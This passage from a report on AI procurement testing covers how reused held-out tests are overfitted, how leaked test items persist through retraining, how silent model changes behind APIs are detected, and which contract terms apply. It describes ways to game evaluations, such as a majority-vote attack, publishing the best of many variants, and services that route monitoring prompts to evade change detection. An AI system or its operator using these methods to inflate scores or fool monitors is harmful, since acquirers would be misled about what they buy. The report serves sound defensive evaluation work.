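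In practice the vendor designs its second version after hearing about the first. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, deal with this by counting every version the vendor might have submitted. If it hears only "pass" or "fail", there is one possible first version, two possible second versions (one for each answer), four possible third versions, and so on up to 512 possible tenth versions. That makes 1,023 in all. The vendor will build only ten of them, but the full list depends on the vendor's plans and not on which items the evaluator drew, so the formula still applies:

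√( ln(2 × 1,023 / 0.05) / 4,000 ) = √(10.62 / 4,000) = 0.052

The evaluator can be 95% confident that all ten scores are within 5.2 points of the truth, however cleverly the vendor uses the answers.

If the vendor learns its exact scores, each test has 2,001 possible results, from 0 to 2,000 correct. The list of possible versions grows to 1 + 2,001 + … + 2,001⁹, or about 5 × 10²⁹, and the error becomes √(72.1 / 4,000), or 13.4 percentage points.

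The acquirer could instead split the items into ten packs of 200 and use each pack once. No version then depends on the items used to test it, so N is only 10. But *n* falls to 200, and the error is √(5.99 / 400), or 12.2 points.

| What the vendor hears after each test | Versions to count | Largest error at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all ten tests are over | 10 | 3.9 points |
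| Pass or fail, with testing ending at the first pass | 10 | 3.9 points |
| Pass or fail, with all ten versions tested | 1,023 | 5.2 points |
| Score rounded to a whole percentage | About 10¹⁸ | 10.6 points |
| Exact score | About 5 × 10²⁹ | 13.4 points |
| Exact score on a fresh pack of 200 items | 10 | 12.2 points |

Ending the tests at the first pass adds no error, because a vendor that submits a fifth version must have been told "fail" four times, so it could have planned all ten versions in advance. Even with 100 attempts, the error under this rule is 4.6 points.

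At the other extreme, an evaluator might tell the vendor which items its model got wrong. Each test then has 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible results, and the margin of error for the second version is already 59 points, too wide to be useful.

The slight advantage the table shows for ten packs over exact scores on one large set holds only against a hostile vendor. If the vendor ignores its scores, the ordinary margin of error for a model near 80% is 5.5 points on 200 items and 1.8 points on 2,000. Packs also let the evaluator show the vendor every item after a round, and a leak spoils only one pack.

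The figures in the table are upper limits, and actual errors will usually be much smaller. Blum and Hardt describe an attack whose errors come closer to these limits as the number of submissions grows. On a yes-or-no test, the attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and takes their majority answer for each item. Each set kept agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and taking the majority combines these small advantages. The final answers score well on the test but are no better than guessing on other items.

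A vendor could do this without seeing any questions by having its model choose answers by an arbitrary rule about their wording. On a 2,000-item test, even an improved attack that reverses the below-average answers would gain only about 2 points with nine random submissions, but about 14 with 400. Ten exact scores are therefore probably less dangerous than the formula allows, but a vendor that can submit hundreds of versions is a serious problem.

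### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions in which people submit many versions and want to see a running score. The evaluator first chooses a margin, such as 1 point, and then follows these steps:

1. Score the new version on the hidden items.
2. Compare its score with the best score released so far.
3. If the new score is better by more than the margin, round it to the nearest multiple of the margin and release it as the new best.
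4. Otherwise, repeat the old best score.

Suppose four versions score 78.2%, 78.9%, 80.1% and 79.5%. With a margin of 1 point, the vendor hears 78, 78, 80 and 80. It learns that the third version was a clear improvement but learns nothing about the small differences, which are mostly luck.

The Ladder's worst-case error grows roughly with the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*, where *k* is the number of submissions, while the voting attack on exact scores gains in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). The Ladder therefore helps most when there are many submissions. For ten versions and a 5-point margin, the same counting method gives the Ladder an error of 7.1 points before rounding, compared with 8.8 points for rounding every score to the nearest 5 points.

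Blum and Hardt also tried a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin from the standard error of the difference between two submissions. Under the voting attack on a set of 4,000 labels, its scores were only slightly biased, while nearly exact scores quickly became misleading. When they reran a real photo-rating contest with 1,785 submissions, the top ten changed only slightly, which suggests that the Ladder would do little harm to honest participants.

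A participant can weaken the protection by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A vendor could get the same advantage if several resellers submitted versions of its model and shared the results.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues wanted an analyst to be able to check many findings against the same hidden data. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, needs a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget for the number of times it may reveal a discrepancy. It then works as follows:

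1. Take a model and calculate its scores on the training data and on the holdout data.
2. Add a small random amount to the threshold.
3. If the gap between the two scores is below the threshold, return the training score. The analyst learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, return the holdout score with some random noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
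5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The noise hides how much any single item affected the answer. When Dwork and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment with Thresholdout, the classifier no longer overfitted the holdout set. The reported accuracy could still be wrong by up to about 4 points, because the algorithm does not correct gaps below the threshold.

An outside evaluator usually lacks the vendor's training data, but the proof holds wherever the first score comes from. The vendor could submit its own estimate, based on the developer's test set. The evaluator reveals almost nothing by confirming an accurate estimate, but correcting an exaggerated one uses up part of the budget.

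Thresholdout's theoretical guarantee requires far more data than most acquirers have. For ten checks accurate to 5 points at 95% confidence, with a budget of one, the main theorem needs about 4 million items. Dwork and colleagues used less cautious settings in their experiment and said the settings in the proof were not meant for direct use. With 2,000 items, Thresholdout is a reasonable precaution, but pass-or-fail answers come with a guarantee the acquirer can calculate.

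### ImageNet and Kaggle

By these standards, some well-known public tests should have become useless years ago. Researchers had spent almost a decade tuning their models to ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, and CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues then built new test sets for both by repeating the original procedures, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

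Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set. The pattern across models suggests that overfitting to the old images was not the main cause. Overfitting would have made newer models lose more points than older ones, but the best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss of 10.7 points, while the much older AlexNet lost 12.5. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

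Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the images that human annotators had most readily matched to their labels, models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test. But they could not rule out overfitting that had lowered every model's score by about the same number of points.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a cleaner comparison. It usually splits each test set at random into a public part, on which contestants see their scores, and a private part, which decides the winner. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) and found little sign of overfitting. Among the competitions scored by accuracy, the most popular had more than 35,000 submissions, and the public and private scores matched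 closely even for the top tenth of them. In other large competitions, the two scores of the best submissions differed by about 1 point.

Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had larger gaps. One had not split its data properly, and the others had very little independent data, such as a public set of 90 items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum, five times as many as in the example above.

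The good results have several plausible explanations. Blum and Hardt point out that people who react only to clear improvements are effectively following the Ladder, even if they see exact scores. Recht and colleagues add that standard training methods may produce a fairly narrow range of models, and that their CIFAR-10 models made many of the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) develops this explanation. When two models fail on mostly the same items, luck has less effect on which one scores higher.

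Automated tuning is less reassuring, because a program can select for very small improvements. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found overfitting of this kind in about 40% of tuning runs.

### Why a vendor may behave differently

Kaggle contestants had little reason to overfit the public score, because the private one decided who won. A vendor has much more reason to overfit a reused test if the acquirer bases payment on it. The vendor can also produce new versions with little effort by changing a prompt or a setting, and it may have many engineers working to raise the score.

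More detailed feedback makes deliberate overfitting easier. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes an attack on several language-model benchmarks. One attacker learned only when a submission set a new record for the overall score, much as under the Ladder. A second attacker also received task-by-task results for any submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. On one benchmark, the score gap at the 90th percentile was 3.5 points for the first attacker and 11.9 for the second. The submission that ranked first on the test failed to rank first on held-out data 61% of the time with limited feedback and every time with detailed feedback.

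An acquirer that sends a vendor separate scores for, say, ten subjects gives it much more information than one overall score would. The results for the limited feedback also show that rewarding only scores that clearly beat the previous best does not fully protect against someone who is trying to win.

### Testing many variants and publishing the best

Publishing only the best score from many variants is misleading even if the vendor learns nothing from the other results. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta variants on the main Chatbot Arena leaderboard and 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. The later version of their paper reports that one of the 27 tests led to a public release in second place.

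They also entered two different variants of one of their own models, both serious candidates for release. The variants were rated 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. The paper's simulation of the benefit is harder to use, because one passage reports about 100 points for 10 variants and another reports about 50 points for 20.

The leaderboard's operator, Arena, replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 tests with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points. On the usual rating scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of comparisons. Arena also argued that ordinary noise explained why two identical models received different ratings in the researchers' experiment.

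A vendor that publishes only its best result exploits ordinary noise. The margins of error in that experiment were about 21 points either way, so the best of 27 identical models would look about 20 points better than it was. This benefit shrinks with more votes, which explains much of the disagreement.

Arena argues more convincingly that its users keep voting after a model is released, and these new votes gradually remove the effect of luck from its rating. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 30, 2026, still allows vendors to test several unreleased variants, but marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough votes arrive after release. A fixed held-out set gains no new data after release, so an acquirer has to reserve some unused items and test the chosen version on them.

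The operators also defended private testing as a way to find the variant people like best, which The Decoder quotes them as calling "a positive thing". This is good for the customer if they get that variant. However, Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which the operators said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customized to appeal to human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer.

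Small leads deserve particular suspicion. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 13 occasions when a new model took first place on a leaderboard. The median improvement was 0.8 points, and seven of the 13 improvements were smaller than the estimated inflation from picking the winner. When an acquirer chooses between two bidders, a lead of this size could easily be due to luck.

### What limits on feedback can and cannot buy

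Limiting feedback lets an acquirer use an expensive set of items several times and still know how wrong the scores could be. But allowing for that error makes it harder for honest vendors to pass. If the acquirer needs a true score of 80% and testing ends at the first pass, it has to set the pass mark at about 84% to allow for the 3.9-point error. A model with a true score of 84% will then fail about half the time on any one attempt.

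A vendor told only that its system failed also has little idea what to fix. The acquirer can give the vendor a separate set of practice items, or retire part of the held-out set and share that part. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets for this reason and turning each one into a validation set after its round of testing.

The calculation covers only the feedback that the evaluator counted. If an official mentions over the phone that the model did badly on tables, the vendor has learned something the formula leaves out. Leaked test items are worse, because a vendor that has them doesn't need the scores to tune its model to the test.

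Limits on feedback also cannot make the items a good sample of the acquirer's work. Recht and colleagues shifted average accuracy by about 14 points just by changing how they selected correctly labeled photographs from the same source. That shift is larger than the worst-case error from giving a vendor ten exact scores.

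## Whether held-out tests stay valid after the vendor retrains the model

Suppose an acquirer tests a model in March with 500 held-out questions, and the model passes with a score of 86%. In September the vendor replaces it with a newer model. The acquirer must then find out whether the vendor's promise not to train on the questions covers the new model, whether the new model was trained on them anyway, and whether the 86% is still a good estimate of performance.

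A well-worded contract will cover every later model, and the acquirer can reuse the test questions if the vendor still hasn't seen them. But the old score doesn't apply to the retrained model, because retraining changes the weights. The acquirer can't know how well the new model works until someone tests it.

### Whether the vendor's duties cover the next model

A contract binds a company, so it can cover models that don't exist yet. But if the contract bars the vendor from training "the Model" on test data and defines the Model as one version named in an appendix, the ban doesn't cover that version's successor. OMB's rule avoids this problem by covering any publicly or commercially available AI. The training ban in GSA's June draft also avoided it by covering any AI models that the vendor provides, according to Pullin and colleagues.

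If the ban on training on the test questions ends with the contract, the vendor can train on them the next day. An agency that later buys from the same vendor and reuses those questions may then unknowingly test a contaminated model.

GSA's final clause partly deals with the problem of models retrained on test questions. At the end of the contract, the vendor must permanently delete government data and custom developments, including fine-tuned weights and backups, and document the deletion (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). This would remove a government copy of the model that had learned the test questions. It probably wouldn't remove the vendor's main product if that had been trained on logged questions, because the agency would have to argue that a model sold to thousands of customers is a "derivative" of its data.

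When a reseller switches a service from one developer's model to another's, the first developer may still have the March test questions in its logs, so its duties regarding those questions need to continue after its subcontract ends.

Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers can decide whether to add the GSA clause to older contracts, so agencies with those contracts may have none of this protection.

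The government's right to test carries over more easily to a retrained model. According to Zava, the final clause lets the government run its own automated benchmarks on the system as deployed and configured for its users. That right applies to whichever model is running on the day of the test. By contrast, a right to inspect the weights delivered in March would not cover a model retrained after that.

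### How test questions reach a later model

The vendor could not have trained on the questions before the March test, because nobody outside the agency had them. But if the model ran on the vendor's servers during the test, the vendor's logs now contain all 500 questions, and an automated process could include them in September's training data without anyone deciding to cheat.

Each time the vendor retrains the model on newer data, it may learn leaked test questions that the previous version did not. Suppose a contractor posts 20 of the questions in a public code repository in May, after the March version was trained. The September version could learn them from that repository, so a check that found no contamination in March is not evidence that the September version is uncontaminated.

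Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote, which is called synthetic data. If the older model learned the test questions, some of its text may contain reworded copies of them. This can happen even if the vendor has truthfully certified that it deleted every original question. The June draft counted synthetic data as government data when it came from the government's use of the model, but that definition would be harder to apply to exercises that the vendor generated on its own. An acquirer can close this gap by also banning training on material derived from its test items.

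Even if no test data leaks, a vendor can make a score out of date by changing the model without telling anyone. The agency then continues to rely on the 86% score, which came from testing a model its staff no longer use.

### How quickly a model forgets leaked questions

There is some evidence that a leaked question can become usable again once the vendor has trained the model on enough other text. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch and put questions from seven public tests into the training data. They repeated some questions more often than others and kept 10,000 out for comparison.

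The table shows the models' accuracy when the copies were scattered at random through training.

| Size of model | Questions kept out | In training 4 times | 12 times | 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 1.6 billion parameters | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

The researchers then tested whether the model would forget the test questions after further training. They measured training in units called Chinchillas, named after a model whose developers recommended about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. For the 124-million-parameter model, one Chinchilla is about 2.5 billion tokens. They added the test questions only during the second Chinchilla, then continued training on other text.

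After one more Chinchilla of new text (about 20 tokens per model parameter), the model still did better on the leaked questions, whether they had appeared in its training data four times or 144. After five more, the advantage had disappeared, even for questions that had appeared 144 times. When the additional training repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text, some of the advantage remained.

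*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated this experiment and also found substantial forgetting. A small effect remained for questions repeated 144 times, but the paper suggests those questions may just have been slightly easier.

Bordt and colleagues also tried a larger model, OLMo-7B, whose developers had published partly trained versions. Putting every question from four tests into its training data four times raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. They then continued training for 13% of the remaining run, which removed 87% of the gain. On two of the tests, the model no longer did significantly better than before they added the questions. On the other two, its accuracy was still about 2 points too high.

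In the earlier pass-mark example, memorizing a quarter of the test added 5 points. If forgetting occurred at the same rate in that example, 0.65 of those points would remain, too little to matter in most purchases.

An acquirer can't count on further training to make a model forget leaked test questions, mainly because the leak is likely to happen late. The experiments put test questions into pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Logged prompts and bug reports are most likely to enter later, when the vendor fine-tunes the model, and little fresh text may follow. For a model with 70 billion parameters, five times the training data recommended by the Chinchilla scaling rule (about 20 tokens per parameter) would be 7 trillion tokens. A fine-tuning run might use 100 million, which is 70,000 times less, although fewer than 7 trillion might be enough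 if the model saw each question only a few times.

If the questions stay in a dataset that the vendor uses for every new model, each model learns them again. Bordt and colleagues also found that spacing the copies of a question evenly through training produced the strongest effect, so models may best retain questions that keep reappearing in the data.

For very large models, the researchers could only estimate forgetting. They used weight decay, a common training method that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The share of an early update that remains is

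(1 − learning rate × decay setting), multiplied by itself once for each later step

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each training step leaves 99.997% of an earlier update in place. After 100,000 steps, about 5% of that update is left. In the small model, forgetting was faster than this calculation predicted. Using the training settings of larger models, the researchers estimated that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Meta's Llama 3 405B the first 10%. A test question in the other 90% of Llama's data might still have affected its score.

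These experiments also used exact copies of the questions, so a model may forget reworded versions, or methods of solving a problem, at a different speed.

### Whether retraining hides the evidence

If a retrained model forgets leaked test questions, its next score is more accurate, but the acquirer has a harder time proving the breach. Planted marks and prompts that test for word-for-word recall work only while the model retains the leaked text. Bordt and colleagues warn that models may forget random strings and test questions at different rates, so a canary string could disappear before or after the leak stops raising the score.

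Methods that use word probabilities to check whether a model has trained on test problems may miss reinforcement learning on them. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on some of the MATH-500 problems. The model then solved 17.0% of those problems and 8.8% of the others, but the methods did no better than chance at identifying which problems it had trained on. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data left a much clearer trace in the probabilities.

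*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that these methods become unreliable. It proposes checking how varied the model's next-word choices are, because reinforcement learning can make a model settle on a narrow set of answers.

Another approach is to examine the model's internal calculations, which requires access to its weights. *LaRA* (2026) reports that the signals from trained and untrained problems grew more different as reinforcement learning continued. This is promising, but the experiment used only 30 leaked problems per model, and the models were still being trained on them. An acquirer needs to know how much of that difference remains after the vendor stops using the leaked questions, which is a harder case.

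The accuracy gap in the Qwen experiment suggests that randomly selecting questions could still expose such a leak if the acquirer compares correct answers instead of probabilities. But the gap was uncertain, with a 95% range of about 1 to 16 points, so a small test could easily miss a leak.

An acquirer that suspects a breach should check each version soon after release, while the previous one is still available. If it waits for two more rounds of training, a negative result will be hard to interpret.

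### Asking the vendor to remove a question

A vendor that admits to training on test questions may offer to remove them from the model by "unlearning". This usually means training the model further to make it worse at the chosen material while trying to preserve everything else. It takes much less computation than retraining from a version saved before the leak.

Unlearning often hides knowledge without deleting it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned "unlearned" models on some of the supposedly removed facts. This restored 88% of the original accuracy on other removed facts, which nobody could have guessed from the ones used in fine-tuning. Ordinary retraining might bring back some unlearned test answers in the same way.

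Unlearning can also make the score too low, because a model trained to avoid certain answers may fail questions it could have solved before the leak. The acquirer would have no simple way to correct the score.

If the vendor has only some of the questions, the agency must also avoid revealing the rest when it explains what to remove. Retiring the exposed questions is simpler and safer. The vendor should still delete them from its training files, or the next model may learn them too.

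### Noticing that a service has changed

When a vendor delivers the weights, the acquirer can compare hashes to check whether the model has changed. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the acquirer usually sees only the model's answers. These vary a little between requests even when the model is the same, so detecting a change requires a statistical test.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected two batches of answers to the same prompts and measured how similar the answers were within each batch and between the batches. The distance between the batches is

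similarity within the first + similarity within the second − 2 × similarity between them

For example, suppose two answers from the first batch match at 30% of character positions on average, two from the second at 32%, and one from each at 29.5%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.295 = 0.03. If the same model wrote both batches, the distance should be close to zero. To see how large it could be by chance, an evaluator can mix the answers and split them at random into two batches many times, recalculating the distance each time.

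The researchers tested this method on models they had altered in known ways, such as by storing the weights less precisely to save money. With about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, its median detection rate was 77.4%. It could also detect a small amount of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on computer code changed how the model continued Wikipedia articles, so an acquirer does not need prompts on the subject the vendor retrained the model on.

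In the summer of 2024, researchers tested whether 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave the same answers as the weights Meta had published. Eleven gave different answers. One service's answers differed from the real Llama model's about as much as those of another company's model did. The difference could have come from compressed weights or other settings, so it doesn't show that the service had substituted another model. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. Their paper discloses this and says that none of the providers saw the results before publication.

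Each check cost less than a dollar, but daily checks on many services would still add up. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a cheaper method that uses "border inputs", which are prompts where a model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words. A very small change to the weights can make the model choose the same word every time.

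Suppose a model answers a prompt "yes" or "no" with equal probability. The acquirer asks three times and gets "yes" each time. An unchanged model would give three identical answers a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that the model has changed. The probability that an unchanged model would give three identical answers on each of five such prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000, assuming the answers are independent.

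Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public changelog confirmed that one of these services, Together AI, had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. The researchers had chosen relatively cheap services, many of which sold other companies' models, so the rate may differ for a large developer's own service.

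Hourly checks would cost an estimated average of $0.52 per service per year, so an agency has little reason not to run them. The checks use random prompts instead of test questions, so they don't expose any of the held-out set. The agency should collect the first batch of answers on the day it runs the official test.

The method can't show whether a change matters. A new type of processor or a bug could set off the alarm. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's systems in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at their worst, affected 16% of requests to one Claude model. The model's weights may not have changed, but users got worse answers. Whatever the cause, an alarm is a good reason to rerun at least part of the held-out test.

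A dishonest vendor could also try to fool the monitor. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a company that substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests, or recognizes suspicious prompts and sends them to the right model. It recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic. Border inputs are often strange, very short texts, so an agency that distrusts its vendor should use some ordinary prompts as well. Some reasoning models are also harder to monitor because the service hides the first words they produce.

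### What GSA requires when a model changes

Monitoring usually reveals a change after it has happened. A contract can give the acquirer time to test the new model first.

GSA's first draft, in March, required access to successor models and notice before material changes, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). Pullin and colleagues report that the June draft required at least 30 days' notice of planned material changes. BSA, a software industry association, asked GSA to revise the notice requirements.

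Zava describes the final terms, in GSA memo RGO-2026-01:

| Event | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|
| It discontinues or replaces a major version | Make reasonable efforts to provide the successor alongside the old model for at least 30 calendar days |
| It discontinues or replaces a minor version | The same, for at least 15 calendar days |
| It identifies a change that materially worsens performance, truthfulness or safeguards | Notify the government within seven calendar days and describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and any harm found |
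| Another company controls the model and retires it | Notify the government within five business days of hearing from that company, and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available |

The period of overlap is the most useful term for testing because the acquirer can give both models the same unseen questions in the same week and see which ones each gets right. This reduces chance error, as it does with pairs of original and reworded questions. With 500 questions, a difference of about 3 points can be enough to tell the models apart, instead of about 5 with a separate set for each model. This gives the acquirer a good statistical reason to keep its old questions secret instead of writing a completely new test for every version.

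A vendor that promises only "reasonable efforts" might argue that running two models for a month was unreasonable because it was short of computing power. Vendors also number their releases for marketing reasons, so a contract should define a major version by something other than its name.

The seven-day notice period starts only when the vendor identifies the problem, so the agency may not hear about it until weeks after the model changed. If the vendor changes the model on January 1 and doesn't notice the damage until February 10, it can tell the agency on February 17 and still comply. By then, staff will have used the worse model for 47 days.

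The duty also applies only to changes that make the model worse in certain ways. A vendor that accidentally trains on the agency's test questions will see the model's score go up, so it would have no reason to report a loss of performance. The 72-hour rule on violations helps only if the vendor notices the leak.

An agency that buys through a reseller can still have enough time. In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on September 30 that it would retire one Claude model on November 30. A reseller that took the full five business days to pass on the notice would have told the agency on October 7, leaving it 54 days. If a developer gave three weeks' notice, the agency would have far less time, and the reseller might be unable to change that.

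If the new model fails the test, the government can suspend its use at any time, according to Will. But the government may not be able to keep the old model running, which would leave staff who depend on the service without either model. Before signing, an agency should find out how long the old model will remain available after a failed test.

### Medical devices and the Pentagon's 30-day target

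The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more demanding system for software in medical devices. Since 2022, Congress has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will retrain and test the software, and what results would stop a release. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

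This is a good model for an AI contract because the two sides agree on the test before they know whether the new version will pass. That prevents the vendor from asking for an easier standard after a bad result and the agency from inventing a harder one to get out of the contract. A change outside the plan generally has to go back to the FDA if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The rough equivalent in an AI contract is a new acceptance test.

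The FDA's system protects test data less well than an outside evaluator would, because the company often holds the data. If the company wants to reuse the data, it may need the firewall mentioned earlier between the data and its developers. The firewall becomes more important with repeated retraining, because each round gives engineers a new reason to look at the failures. An agency borrowing the FDA's approach should keep the test questions itself.

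In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed officials to have the latest models available for use within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them.

Thirty days is probably too short to write a held-out test, though it is long enough to run one. The engineers who checked SWE-bench Pro spent 404 hours on 731 tasks, about 33 minutes each. At that rate, one person would need almost seven working weeks to check 500 new questions, not including the time to write them. The department would also need time to get security approval, install the model on its networks and settle any dispute about the results.

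A program office can meet the target and still test properly if it has the questions, answer key and scoring software ready before the model is released. An office that starts writing questions on the release date will have to miss the target, reuse questions the vendor may have seen or accept the vendor's own scores. The department's testing manual does not yet cover generative AI, so its rule on withheld data would not stop an office from accepting the vendor's scores.

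### Which terms carry over and when to replace the questions

Some contract terms apply to the vendor's conduct and can last through any number of model changes. Others describe a particular set of weights.

| Contract term | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Ban on training with test items | Still applies if it covers all models and outlasts the contract |
| Secrecy and deletion of test items | Still applies, but the acquirer needs a new deletion record if it sent the items again |
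| Government's right to run its own tests | Still applies if it covers the system in use |
| Test score and acceptance certificate | Describe the old model, so the acquirer has to test again |
| Hash of the weights | Identifies only the old file |
| Provenance record | Needs an update covering the new training |
| Finding that a model was not contaminated | Applies only to the version that the evaluator checked |

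Whether the acquirer also needs new questions depends mostly on who has seen the old ones. If the March test ran on the acquirer's computers and nothing leaked, the acquirer can reuse the questions in September, but the limits on feedback still matter. In the earlier example of ten versions tested on 2,000 items, the margin for pass-or-fail answers would be 5.2 points instead of 3.9, because the vendor keeps submitting new versions after one has passed.

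If the acquirer sent the questions to the vendor's servers under a contract that bans training on them, it can cautiously reuse them, but it should add some that it has never sent to anyone. Suppose the retrained model scores near 80% on 500 old questions and 250 new ones. If the acquirer originally assigned the questions to the two sets at random, a gap of about 6 points between them would be larger than chance usually produces. A smaller leak could still go unnoticed, so for an important purchase the acquirer should use more than 250 new questions and base its decision on them.

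If the vendor received the questions to repair its model, or someone published them, the acquirer should replace them before testing any later version. It shouldn't reuse them just because the vendor has since retrained the model. The experiments on forgetting are encouraging, but they don't show what is still in the vendor's training files.

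## What evaluators can check with weights and training records

An evaluator can learn little about the vendor's training files from a model's answers, and the acquirer must usually rely on the vendor's statements for the rest. How much an evaluator can verify depends on what the vendor lets it see and on who owns the computers that run the test, because the owner can usually see the questions.

### Levels of access

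| What the evaluator gets | Checks this adds | Who can see the test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the vendor's servers | Scoring a held-out set, comparing old and new questions, looking for planted answers | The evaluator and the vendor |
| Answers with token probabilities | The ordering test, canary strings, more precise scores | The evaluator and the vendor |
| Weights, run on the acquirer's computers | Hashing the file, looking for watermarks and internal signs of training, fine-tuning, retesting the same version later | The evaluator and the acquirer |
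| Weights and training data | Searching for test items, checking dates, tracing a leak to its source | The evaluator and the acquirer, if the evaluator controls the search |

Token probabilities make a small test more informative. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question 60% of the time. The evaluator can read that 60% from the token probabilities, whereas a single answer shows only whether the model was right that time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists this reduction in chance error among the benefits of deeper access.

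An acquirer gains most from running the weights on its own computers, because the test questions then never enter the vendor's logs. It can reuse those questions, subject to the limits on feedback. It can also keep a copy of the model and test it with questions written a year later, even if the vendor has since replaced the model.

Timing can give the acquirer even stronger evidence. Suppose the vendor sends a hash of its weights on March 1, the evaluator writes new questions during March, and the vendor delivers the weights in April. If the delivered weights match the hash, the model can't have learned those questions, because its weights were final before the questions existed. The evaluator can establish this without searching any training data. The argument fails if the evaluator adapted the questions from older material that the vendor might have had.

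A vendor that won't let anyone read its weights can still deliver the model inside a sealed program, as face recognition companies do for NIST. The evaluator then can't run checks that need the weights file, but its test questions stay private as long as it blocks the program's network connection. The evaluator also needs hardware with enough memory to hold the model. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two 80-gigabyte processors.

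### Whether answers alone are enough

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors miss too much with black-box access, which lets them see only a model's outputs. White-box access adds the weights and internal calculations, and "outside-the-box" access adds the training data, code and the developer's own test results.

Much of their evidence comes from safety audits, in which the auditor looks for inputs that make a model misbehave. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input will push the model toward a failure instead of guessing. An agency that wants to know how accurately a model sorts benefit claims has less use for such calculations.

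Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the test can change how the model answers those cases without fixing the underlying fault, and that auditors who can't see the training data have more trouble avoiding contamination. An evaluator with the weights can use fine-tuning to check a vendor's claim that its model has "unlearned" leaked questions.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats output-only access as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that this access lets auditors test the actual system and repeat queries easily, without needing to know how the model works inside. Google went further in 2021, telling the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is reasonable for measuring accuracy,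 since a score on enough unseen questions is better evidence than a reading of the code. But the model's answers alone can't establish that the questions were unseen.

Access had improved only somewhat by 2026. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators of dangerous capabilities still often get output-only access, little technical information, and days instead of weeks for testing. For example, the UK's AI institute and the evaluation company Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also cites 2025 experiments in which access to a model's internal activity gave more robust results than queries alone. It suggests output-only access for minor updates and full access when the release decision depends on the results.

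Both papers rank access mainly by how much of the model the evaluator can see, but an acquirer also has to consider how much of the test is exposed to the vendor. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect evaluators' private material especially poorly.

### Theft and trade secrets

A vendor that shares its weights risks having them copied. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying and may be able to remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it. Charnock and colleagues add that token probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's design, and that an evaluator who works for several AI companies may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Supervising a long evaluation also takes the vendor's staff time.

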